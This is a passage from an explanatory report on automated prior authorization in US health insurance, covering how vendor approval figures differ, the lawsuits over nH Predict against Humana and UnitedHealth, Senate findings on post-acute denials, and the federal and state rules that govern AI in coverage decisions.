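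Investors and buyers evidently expect demand for this kind of software. *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that R1, which manages billing for providers, had agreed to buy Humata for an undisclosed sum.

### Why the figures can't be compared directly

These programmes' results can't be ranked against Humana's 70% of transactions through athenahealth or Ochsner's faster drug requests through Latent, because the figures measure different things.

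| Figure | What it counts | Who reports it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer spinal injections | Injections that patients received | University researchers | Other states |
| 15 to 20 days for an answer | Time from request to decision | A Washington hospital system | Its own earlier times |
| 62%, then 84% approved | Requests in Texas, before and after physician review | PYMNTS, citing a press report | None |
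| 88% "immediate yes" | Only requests that the clinical data support | Humata | None |
| 56% less review time | Work at the insurer | Optum | Before and after, no separate group described |
| 96% approved first time | Requests sent with Optum's tool | Optum | None described |

Approval rates depend heavily on which requests are counted. Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* requires an 80% approval rate for an exemption in Washington, but it counts only the last submission of each request and leaves out any that Virtix dismissed. Imagine a practice that sends 20 requests. Virtix approves 12 on first submission and five more after the practice resubmits them, rejects one for good, and dismisses two. The practice's approval rate is 60% on first submission, 85% after resubmissions, and 94% by Virtix's method.

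Humata's 88% has the opposite problem, because it leaves out requests that the evidence doesn't support. If 62% of requests in Oklahoma had adequate evidence (the Texas figure, used only for illustration), immediately approving 88% of those would mean approving about 55% of all requests, close to the 53% from Ochsner and Humana's 2021 project.

The share of touchless approvals depends on the mix of services. Suppose the same software can complete 90% of imaging requests but only 30% of surgical ones. A programme with 80% imaging and 20% surgical requests would have a touchless share of 78%. If those proportions were reversed, the share would be 42%. Worse software, which completed 80% of imaging requests and 20% of surgical ones, would still reach 68% in the first programme, far above the better software's 42% in the second. The Massachusetts project is starting with MRI scans, so a high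 first figure would not be very surprising.

Time figures are just as hard to interpret. A 56% cut in a 20-minute review saves the insurer about 11 minutes, which the patient wouldn't notice if the request had first spent four days in a queue. WISeR's three-day limit doesn't capture the patient's whole wait either, because it restarts with each resubmission. A contractor could meet the limit three times while the patient waited several weeks for the practice to find the right documents.

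The most useful measure for patients would be the number of days from the doctor's order to treatment, including orders that never lead to treatment, but none of the companies reports it. Minutes of staff time also matter, but mainly to the organisations that pay the staff.

### What might separate the smoother programmes from the troubled one

Any explanation for the contrast is inference, because nobody has compared these programmes directly. The contrast may also partly reflect uneven scrutiny. Hospitals, senators, journalists and litigants have all examined WISeR, whereas nearly everything public about Optum's tools comes from Optum and its partners. Optum's programme might look worse too if its internal records were published.

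The supplier doesn't seem to be the main difference between the programmes, because the same companies work on both sides of the comparison. Humata reviews requests for Medicare in Oklahoma, supplies Optum's tool for providers, and is working with Tufts. Cohere serves both Humana and the Medicare trial in Texas. However, preparing a request is a different job from reviewing one.

A more likely reason is that the requirement WISeR introduced was mostly new. Even perfect software would have added a step for Curry, whose injections had needed no approval before. Humana already requires approval for much care, so at Ochsner the software replaces work staff already do. This difference is probably the most important reason not to use WISeR to predict the pilot's results. It would no longer hold if Humana responded to cheap processing by requiring approval for more services.

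Access to the chart probably also matters. In the Medicare trial, staff log in to a portal and upload records, and a reviewer who can't see the rest of the chart looks for the evidence. Pages can go missing, and staff may get repeated requests for the same image. The tools from Optum and the software at Tufts start inside the health record, as the Humana pilot does. But Webb's four notes about numbness were in the request and the reviewer still got it wrong, so shared records would prevent only some of the errors.

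CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and started it in six states at once about six months later, although Innovaccer warned that it hadn't had time to test its software with providers. Tufts and Blue Cross are starting with one type of service. Ochsner has exchanged requests with Humana electronically since its 2021 project, so the pilot should avoid at least the missing letters and closed portals.

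Payment is the hardest factor to judge. The contractors' share of the savings gives them a reason to deny, and Virtix's record fits that explanation, but Cohere worked under the same basic scheme and approved 84%. Humana has a reason to deny too, because it receives fixed payments and keeps everything it doesn't spend on care, at least at first, while a WISeR contractor keeps only a percentage of what Medicare doesn't spend. But unlike the contractors, Humana also has longer-term reasons not to restrict care too much.

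## Could automation deny patients care they should get?

Critics of AI in prior authorization fear that insurers will use it to refuse more care. An insurer that saves money on each denial could let software refuse requests or influence the employees who refuse them. A fault in one program could then affect thousands of patients, few of whom would appeal. In a July letter to Humana, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited the AMA's survey as evidence that most providers expect such tools to increase denials or think they already have.

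Most of the public evidence concerns post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay. They may go to a skilled nursing facility, an inpatient rehabilitation facility for intensive therapy, or a long-term acute care hospital for complex needs. These stays are expensive, and patients often need the insurer's decision while they are still in the hospital.

### The lawsuit against Humana

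*Barrows v. Humana* began in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. The plaintiffs are four members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans and the estate of a fifth, and they want to represent members nationwide. Their case concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth. NaviHealth is a UnitedHealth subsidiary that has worked for Humana under contract since 2017.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients. The result is an estimate of how long the patient will need care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts the tool's database at about six million patients. (Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises insurers.)

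The plaintiffs allege that Humana let this estimate override doctors' recommendations. They say employees risked their jobs if they departed from it, and that Humana refused to show patients the tool's reports. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says Humana denied her the same care seven times in a month, even though she kept winning her appeals, and five more times after a later hospital stay.

Humana calls the allegations "categorically false". In the two sides' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), it says it did not use nH Predict to make adverse coverage decisions, and that physicians made every denial individually under Medicare's criteria. It also says the tool probably played no part in the care of millions of members the plaintiffs want to represent, or of at least one plaintiff.

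Both accounts could be partly true. A physician could sign every denial and still follow the tool's estimate nearly every time.

In August 2025 the court let four claims proceed: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment, and fraud. It dismissed four others because federal Medicare law overrides them, which the plaintiffs had conceded for three. It also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process before suing. If their allegations are true, some patients suffered medical setbacks that a later payment can't repair, and repeated new denials kept them from completing that process.

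The court did not rule on what Humana actually did, because at this stage it had to take the allegations as true. The surviving claims are also narrow and depend on whether Humana promised members an individual assessment by medical professionals and then used AI instead. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong, so even a victory might not show how many patients lost care they needed.

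The case is still some way from trial. By July 2026, Humana had given the plaintiffs 14 batches of documents and the plaintiffs had subpoenaed naviHealth, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). The court's scheduling *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026, to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a class of members. Humana's response is due by January 13, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply by April 13, so a ruling on the request is unlikely before spring.

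The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. People often call this a "90% error rate", a phrase that Potter traces to the similar lawsuit against UnitedHealth. But the Humana plaintiffs also allege that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Like KFF's reversal rate, the 90% covers only appealed denials, so the true error rate could be far lower.

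### The UnitedHealth and Cigna cases

The UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns the same tool. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The court dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed.

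UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning future care. According to the memorandum, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide. By UnitedHealth's account, the system at the centre of these lawsuits already reserved denials for physicians, but if the plaintiffs are right, that rule did not protect them.

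*Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care. Those records could show whether employees were free to disagree with the tool. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

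Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors used it to deny claims in batches, at about one claim per second. That case is about bills for care, while the pilot handles requests for approval in advance, but it raises the same question of whether a doctor's signature shows that the doctor reviewed the case.

### What the Senate investigators found

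In October 2024 the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published a report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. Axios (2024) described the report as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of Medicare Advantage. The documents are the insurers' own, but the staff chose which ones to highlight.

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), all three insurers denied post-acute care far more often than other care. UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. CVS's rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it required from members grew by 57.5% while membership grew by about 40%, which is roughly 12% more requests per member.

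Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was more than 16 times its overall rate, compared with about three times at the other two insurers. The ratio is so high partly because Humana rarely denied anything else. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The investigators link the rise to training sessions in which Humana stressed to reviewers that these hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". Some of the increase may have been a return to normal, since Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

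The evidence about Humana is mostly about how it trained people. The investigators wrote that their documents did not show how far Humana used automation or predictive technology to deny requests. They did find signs that Humana's policies gave contractors such as naviHealth more freedom to use these tools, which matters if an outside company supplies the pilot's AI.

The most direct evidence that software can raise denials comes from UnitedHealthcare, which tested a model for authorizing requests automatically in early 2021. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, requests were handled faster and more were denied, and the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If that is right, the software made the reviews more accurate. But it could also have drawn reviewers' attention to reasons for refusing and away from reasons for approving.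 Only an independent review of the denied files could show which explanation is correct.

All three insurers replied that only human reviewers could issue final denials. Blumenthal (2025), the senator who led the investigation, acknowledged this reply in a later letter to Humana but wrote that denials had risen while the companies were investing in predictive technology. This correlation does not show that the technology caused the rise, which could also have come from new managers, new training or a change in the patients.

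Newer figures suggest the pattern has continued. The subcommittee members' 2026 letter cites two reports by the federal health department's inspector general, who examined requests from June 2024. Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. The inspector general called the reason for this gap "unclear". Humana also denied 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, up from 6.3% in 2022. The insurers overturned nearly all the nursing denials that patients or providers appealed.

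nH Predict probably doesn't explain the 72%. In the Minnesota case, a sworn statement from UnitedHealth's side says that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. If naviHealth worked the same way for Humana, then Humana's very high denial rate for rehabilitation arose without the tool at the centre of the lawsuit.

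### Cases that reach an independent reviewer

Some patients can appeal a denial through independent medical review, where an outside physician decides whether they need the care. *Humana’s insurance leader is retiring* (2025), a Becker's Hospital Review newsletter, lists a study that found health plans were losing nearly half of these cases. The item doesn't give the state or the number of cases, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for Humana or Louisiana.

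Even with those details, the result would apply to an unusual group of denials, because most patients never appeal and insurers reverse many denials themselves before an outsider sees them. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and its members appeal at the rate KFF found in Medicare Advantage. They would appeal 115, and the insurer would reverse about 93. If the other 22 all went to an independent reviewer who sided with half the patients, the reviewer would overturn 11 of the original 1,000.

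Those 11 cases can't show how many of the 885 unappealed denials were wrong. But the insurer had already reviewed each disputed case twice and still lost half of them, which suggests that a second review by the same company misses many mistakes, whether or not software was involved in the first.

### Software that may approve but not deny

The common safeguard lets software approve requests but allows only a person to deny them. If the software misses the note about Mrs. Landry's rash, a nurse can still find it and approve the operation. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, human review prevented all 460 wrongful denials, but that result depends on the assumption that the reviewers were always right.

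Reviewers may defer to the software. A nurse who opens Mrs. Landry's case might see a summary that reads "no evidence of three months' treatment". She can accept it or search through hundreds of pages. She would also soon learn that most cases in her queue should be denied, which would make her more likely to accept it. In the example, 92% of all requests met the criteria, but only 39% of those the software left for people did. If reviewers accepted the software's doubts unchecked in one case out of five, they would wrongly deny 92 of the 460 patients.

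The Senate investigators warned in 2024 that reviewers may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" a tool's recommendations even if the tool can only approve. Potter, citing earlier reporting on naviHealth's internal documents, writes that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. These accounts are evidence of pressure, but they don't measure how often it changed reviewers' decisions.

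A good test would give two groups of reviewers the same files, with the software's summary attached for only one group, and compare their decisions. The lawsuits could produce less rigorous but still useful evidence. Topics for document exchange in the Humana case include nH Predict's outputs and the number of denials in cases where naviHealth used it. If reviewers almost never departed from nH Predict's estimates, Humana's claim that each case is decided individually would be hard to believe.

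Reviewers may also have too little time. The Cigna complaint alleges reviews of about a second each, which is too short to read a file. UnitedHealthcare's committee heard in April 2021 that a machine-assisted process cut six to ten minutes from the average review, although the doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. This saving is harder to judge, because it does no harm if reviewers only find notes faster but might if they spend less time reading them.

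Supporters of automation reply that quick approvals free reviewers to spend more time on hard cases. This can work, but only if the insurer keeps enough reviewers. Suppose that, of the 10,000 requests, reviewers used to spend 8 minutes on each of the 8,820 that software can now approve and 25 minutes on each of the other 1,180. If the insurer cuts reviewers' hours by 88%, to match the drop in requests they handle, they have only 10 minutes for each case that used to take 25, and their reviews could become much worse. If it cuts the hours by half, they have 42 minutes for each case, and their reviews could become much better.

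Insurers may have a financial incentive to make the larger cut. CVS estimated that it saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities, and the Senate investigators found that the company's savings from denials far exceeded those from automated approvals. An insurer that spends the freed hours on hard cases gives up savings on staff, and may also end up paying for more care because its reviews are more careful.

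The rule's other weakness is delay. When software doesn't approve a request, the patient has no answer, but the insurer hasn't recorded a denial. A hospital patient waiting for a place in rehabilitation may go home instead, and the family may never appeal because there is no denial to appeal. In Medicare's trial, one of the patients Tahir described went to hospital before the approval for cheaper care arrived. The law limits the wait to seven days, or 72 hours for urgent requests, but that is still a long time for someone who is losing strength in bed.

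Even if an insurer automates no denials, it can lengthen the queue by making the software stricter. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought should be denied. CVS may have been right about some of those cases, but its test shows that the number of patients who get instant approval depends partly on how much the insurer wants to spend.

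The rule is still worth having, because even a slow or hurried reviewer can catch some of the software's mistakes. If denials were automatic, those mistakes would be caught only when patients appealed, which few do.

### Why predicting a discharge date is different

The pilot's software seems to do a different job from nH Predict, so the lawsuits over nH Predict are not evidence about the pilot. The pilot automates requests for approval, probably by checking a patient's chart against written criteria. nH Predict uses what happened to other people to estimate how long a patient will need care.

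An estimate like that can be correct on average and wrong for many patients. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 38 days in a nursing facility. The average is 18 days. If the insurer stopped paying on day 18, it would cut three stays short, one of them by 20 days. A target of keeping each patient's stay within 1% of the estimate would allow about four hours of leeway. If the target applied to the average across many patients, some could stay longer, but only if others left earlier.

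Approval software and software that predicts discharge dates also fail differently. If approval software misses a fact, the patient waits while a person reviews the request. If an insurer acts on a predicted discharge date that is too early, the patient loses coverage partway through care and has to leave, pay or appeal from the facility. Mistakes in approval software are also easier to find, because a nurse can check a quoted note against the chart but can't use the chart to confirm that a patient needs exactly 18 days.

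The distinction would matter less if Humana also used the pilot's software for requests to extend a stay. Software that finds evidence for admitting a patient could also look for signs that the patient no longer meets the criteria, and a reviewer might give those signs too much weight.

### What would show whether the pilot carries this risk

Parduhn reports that the pilot will largely automate the request process. Humans could still review every denial, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. The table lists the facts that would most help answer the question.

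| Fact about the pilot | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues denials | A physician, including at any contractor | Software, or a contractor under looser rules |
| Services covered | Imaging and planned outpatient procedures | Post-acute admissions and extensions of stays |
| What reviewers see | The full chart, with the software's summary as an aid | Only the passages that the software selected |
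| Time for each remaining case | Rises as easy cases disappear | Stays the same or falls |
| Requests without an instant yes | Humana tracks waiting times and withdrawals | Humana counts only formal denials |

Humana may already have answered some of these questions privately. In their 2026 letter, the senators asked whether Humana still bars AI from making final denials in Medicare Advantage, which tools it uses, and what it has done since October 2025 to keep those tools from unduly influencing clinicians. They requested a reply by July 28, more than four months before the pilot became public.

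Inpatient rehabilitation would be the most revealing service to include. If Humana still denies 72% of those requests, approval software that matched its current decisions could approve at most 28% of them. People would still decide the rest, and a patient's chance of approval would depend mainly on how Humana's physicians interpret the coverage criteria.

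## What rules and pledges govern automated prior authorization?

In Medicare Advantage, federal rules let software approve a request on its own but require a clinician to review any denial made on medical grounds. They also restrict which coverage criteria an insurer can use, which limits how Humana's physicians can interpret "medically necessary". Patients with other kinds of insurance have different protections, and some have very few that concern AI.

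### The federal rule on deadlines and electronic requests

CMS issued its Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule, CMS-0057-F, in January 2024. According to CMS (2024), the rule applies to Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, the private insurers that manage plans for those two programmes, and insurers that sell individual plans on the federal marketplace. It doesn't apply to employers' plans.

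Since January 2026, these insurers have had 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven calendar days to answer standard ones, although the marketplace plans are exempt from both limits. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that an insurer can sometimes get an extension of up to 14 days on the seven-day limit.

Insurers must also give a specific reason for each denial. Manatt's examples include citing the coverage criteria, explaining how the documents were inadequate, and describing why the service isn't necessary. Software built on a decision tree can give such a reason, but a classifier usually can't.

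The rule also requires insurers to publish yearly figures on their decisions, with the first set due by March 31, 2026. KFF's denial rates for 2025 come from these figures. They don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so if Humana automated most of its approvals, the public would see, at most, a shorter median decision time.

By January 1, 2027, insurers must run interfaces that let a provider's software check prior authorization requirements, send a request and receive the answer. The answer must be an approval with an end date or condition, a denial with a reason, or a request for more information. It must be electronic but need not be instant, so an insurer can comply by routing requests from the new interface to the nurses who already review them.

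Hospitals have a much lighter duty. To satisfy the new measure in Medicare's reporting programme, a hospital only has to attest that it sent at least one request through such an interface during its 2027 reporting period, or claim an exclusion. Ochsner would meet that standard with its first request in the pilot.

CMS-0057-F excludes all drugs, including infusions given in a clinic. If the pilot includes drugs like the ones in Ochsner's project with Latent, the rule doesn't cover that part. Older Medicare rules set deadlines for drug requests, generally 72 hours for standard requests and 24 for urgent ones.

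In April 2026 CMS proposed to close several of these gaps. According to CMS (2026), the proposal would extend electronic requests to drugs and put the federal marketplace plans under the 72-hour and seven-day limits, both from October 2027. It would also require insurers to follow the FHIR guides for CRD, DTR and PAS, which the 2024 rule only recommends. Insurers would have to publish numbers of requests as well as percentages, which would make denial rates easier to compare from year to year. The proposal is not binding until CMS issues a final rule.

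CMS has cut other reporting requirements at the same time. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) describes the 2027 Medicare Advantage rule, published on April 6, 2026, as part of a broad deregulatory agenda. According to *CMS Finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2026), from the physical therapists' association APTA, the rule drops a required report on prior authorization metrics. CMS evidently kept the metrics under CMS-0057-F, since four days later it proposed to expand them.

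### Which criteria count, and who reviews a denial

A separate rule from April 2023, CMS-4201-F, governs the decision itself. Since January 2024, it has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which include national policies, local policies for the patient's region, and conditions for admission to places such as inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

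An insurer can write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not "fully established". eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* lists three such situations: Medicare has no criteria for the service, its policy explicitly allows coverage beyond the uses it lists, or its general terms need more detail to be applied consistently. The insurer must base its criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or good clinical studies, and publish the criteria with the evidence and its reasoning. In the third situation, it must also show that the benefits of the added detail are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

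CMS explained how this applies to AI in a February 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. CMS said software can assist with coverage decisions, but it can't change the published criteria over time or apply criteria the insurer hasn't published.

That could apply to some choices made in building a decision tree. Suppose Humana's published policy asked for a "stable" weight, and whoever built the tree for Mrs. Landry's operation took that to mean within 3 kilograms. If Humana then denied her request because her weight had varied by 4 kilograms, CMS could treat the 3-kilogram limit as an unpublished criterion, since it isn't in the policy. A confidence threshold seems legally safer, because it determines only whether a person reads the request.

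The decision must also rest on the individual patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. In the memo, CMS wrote that an algorithm that instead relies on a larger data set would break the rule. An insurer can use software to predict how long someone will need post-acute care, but it can't end coverage on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuits say their insurers did not follow a very similar process.

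Under the memo, if a patient leaving hospital meets Medicare's criteria for the type of facility the physician ordered, the insurer also can't deny admission or redirect the patient somewhere cheaper. Humana's denials of 72% of inpatient rehabilitation requests were therefore lawful only where the patient didn't meet the criteria or Humana had another permitted ground. The criteria leave plenty of room for disagreement, though, because one of them is whether the patient can reasonably be expected to benefit significantly from intensive therapy.

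Before an insurer denies all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" must review it, according to FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence, relevant expertise, and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. Approving only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions is a partial denial, so software can't make that decision alone. The regulation doesn't set a minimum review time or address how much weight the reviewer can give to a software summary.

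The table applies these rules to decisions that software makes alone.

| Medicare Advantage requirement | Automated approval | Automated denial on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 72 hours or seven days | Easy to meet | Just as easy to meet |
| Specific reason | Not needed | Needed, for each denial |
| Medicare's or published criteria | Applies, but a patient has no reason to complain | Applies, and a breach is grounds for appeal |
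| Decision based on the individual patient | Met if the software reads the patient's records | Not met if it relies on group data |
| Review by a qualified clinician | Not needed | Needed before the insurer issues the denial, so software can't act alone |
| Effect on later payment | Insurer can rarely reverse it | Patient can appeal |

The rule in the last row gives insurers a reason to be careful with automated approvals. Once a Medicare Advantage insurer has approved care, it can't later refuse to pay on the grounds that the care wasn't medically necessary. It can reopen the decision only for good cause or if there is reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. Good cause can include an obvious error in the evidence the insurer considered, so Humana might argue that a badly misread note qualifies. Otherwise, it would have to pay for care that its software approved by mistake.

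For at least 90 days after someone joins a managed Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer can't require prior authorization for a course of treatment already under way. Given its expected growth in 2026, Humana presumably had many new members in the middle of treatment. If the software checked their charts against the criteria without first checking their enrolment dates, it would be reviewing care that needed no approval.

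### How firm the AI guidance is

The memo interprets the regulations and is easier to withdraw than they are. CMS had proposed specific AI guardrails for Medicare Advantage but announced in April 2025 that it was not finalising them (CMS, 2025). Patil and Graham write in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the guardrails would have barred insurers from discriminating against members when using AI. General anti-discrimination law still applies, and the memo tells insurers to check their tools for bias before using them.

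The memo also cites, as background, a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump has since revoked. The revocation matters little because the memo's argument is based on the regulation, which still included the requirement to consider each patient's own history in July 2026.

Enforcement is the weaker point. CMS planned to audit insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members in 2024, with physicians examining denied requests. The agency can issue warnings, require corrective plans, impose fines, or stop an insurer from enrolling new members. But a review of denied requests misses patients who went without care and never received a formal denial.

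### State laws, with California as an example

California's SB 1120 has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers since January 2025. If they use AI or other software to review medical necessity, the tool must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances, can't rely solely on group data, and can't discriminate. State regulators can inspect the tool, and plans and insurers must periodically review its accuracy.

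The statute bars the tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.

Suppose Mrs. Landry has a daughter in Sacramento who needs the same operation and has a state-regulated plan. If her chart contains all the evidence, the software can probably approve the request. Read literally, the sentence reserving "a determination of medical necessity" for clinicians could cover approvals too, but the sentence before it prohibits only denials, delays and changes. If the dermatologist's letter lacks dates, the software can flag the gap, but a clinician has to decide whether to deny the operation.

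It's less clear whether the software "delays" care when it sends a patient's request to a queue. A strict reading would make any sorting of requests risky, since requests that aren't approved instantly always wait longer than those that are. Insurers will presumably argue that a wait within the normal deadline isn't a delay.

More states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington, although the Illinois law concerns insurers that reduce the billing level of a claim, not prior authorization. Indiana also requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to deny a prior authorization request, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*.

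The state laws reviewed by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) all let AI assist an insurer but not serve as the sole basis for denying care. The laws still differ widely. Iowa lets an algorithm do the initial review but forbids its use as the "sole basis" for a denial, delay or downgrade. An insurer could arguably comply by having a clinician glance at each case. Washington is stricter, requiring human reviewers to evaluate each patient's clinical history, circumstances and provider's recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Utah requires reviewers of denials to use independent medical judgment.

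Automated approvals get much less attention than denials. Georgia's law expressly allows AI to take part in decisions, and National Law Review describes its main limit as applying to adverse determinations. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* is broader because it regulates the basis for insurers' "determinations of medical necessity" when they use AI, and these determinations include approvals.

### Louisiana's withdrawn bill

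Louisiana has no comparable law on AI in coverage decisions. Its general law on prior authorization, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 22:1260.44*, gives insurers two business days for urgent requests and five for standard ones, with more time if they need more information. A denial must include all the reasons and the clinical rationale. If the insurer misses the deadline, it can't later refuse to pay because the provider lacked approval, which is a stronger remedy than anything in CMS-0057-F. The urgent limit can be longer than the federal limit of 72 hours. An insurer that receives an urgent request on a Friday afternoon could take until Tuesday under Louisiana law, but only until Monday under the federal rule.

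Louisiana's *RS 22:1260.46* requires a denial to state the department and credentials of the person authorised to approve or deny the request. The wording implies that a person decides, but it doesn't clearly require that person to have read the file.

Senator Jay Luneau's bill, SB 246, would have gone much further. According to the digest in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB 246 Engrossed* (2026), it would have required a licensed physician to sign every denial, required insurers to tell patients when they used AI, and allowed the state to audit the software. It would also have invalidated any denial to which AI had materially contributed, unless the insurer could show that it had reached the decision independently. Becker's Payer Issues' *Louisiana bill would require human review of AI-driven coverage denials* adds that the physician would have had to review the medical record personally.

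SB 246 would have addressed the rubber-stamp problem more directly than a rule against AI as the "sole basis" for a decision. Under most rules, a patient who suspects that a reviewer simply followed the software has to find evidence of it, usually in the insurer's own files. SB 246 would have shifted the burden of proof to the insurer. It could also have discouraged useful software, since even a summary that helped a physician find the right page might count as a material contribution.

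Luneau shelved the bill in spring 2026 because of a federal threat. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order that sought a single national AI policy, threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws conflicted with it, and directed the Justice Department to take steps towards challenging such laws. Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reports that Luneau cited concern that his bill violated the order and could jeopardise state funding. BIZ Magazine put the broadband money at stake in Louisiana at $800 million. Louisiana Legislature's *Legislative Day History* (2026) lists the bill as withdrawn in the Senate's record for May 28.

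The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress had earlier declined to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws. Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah, all with Republican legislatures, enacted their insurance laws anyway. The threat changed what Louisiana did, but it didn't settle whether states can regulate insurers' AI.

### Why protection depends on the type of plan

SB 246 would probably have done little for the patients in the pilot. Under the federal Medicare statute, the standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation" with respect to those plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. This provision, which Congress widened in 2003, lets insurers run plans in many states under one set of rules. The Kentucky court relied on it to dismiss some of the claims against Humana.

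A state might argue that federal standards can't displace its AI law because CMS has declined to adopt an AI standard. The likely reply is that CMS already regulates who may deny care and on what basis, whatever tools the insurer uses. Courts haven't always agreed on how far the provision reaches, and the contract claims against Humana survived, so federal standards largely, but not wholly, displace state law.

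State insurance law applies to an employer plan if the employer buys coverage from an insurer. If the employer pays for its employees' care itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, the plan is self-funded. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, blocks most state regulation of self-funded plans. The table shows the result for patients in Louisiana who need a service other than a drug.

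| Type of plan | Bound by CMS-0057-F? | Usual limit for a standard request | Could a state AI law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Seven calendar days | Almost certainly not |
| Medicaid managed care | Yes | Seven calendar days | Depends on the law and the state's contracts |
| Federal marketplace plan | Yes, except the time limits | Five business days | Yes |
| Employer plan bought from an insurer | No | Five business days | Yes |
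| Self-funded employer plan | No | 15 days | Generally not |

The 15 days come from Labor Department rules, which also require self-funded plans to give reasons for a denial. Those rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial that involved medical judgment, but they don't clearly require this for the first decision. A patient in a self-funded plan may therefore have the weakest protection against an automated denial.

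Humana no longer offers health insurance through employers, so most of the pilot's patients are probably in Medicare Advantage, with perhaps some in Medicaid. Federal rules are their main protection against a wrongful automated denial. If Ochsner later used the software with other insurers, patients with the same condition and chart could have quite different rights.

### The insurers' and employers' pledges

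In June 2025, dozens of insurers made a joint pledge covering Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and commercial plans. They promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, honour a new member's existing approvals for 90 days, explain denials more clearly, and support electronic requests based on FHIR. They also said that medical professionals would continue to review every request they declined to approve on clinical grounds. For commercial plans, that promise of review goes further than the law requires in many states.

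The promise most relevant to automation is that in 2027 insurers will give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time if the request includes all the necessary documents. The 80% applies only to complete requests that are approved, not to all requests. Suppose an insurer receives 100 electronic requests, of which 60 arrive complete and get approved. It would meet the target by approving 48 of those 60 in real time, even if the other 52 requests all had to wait.

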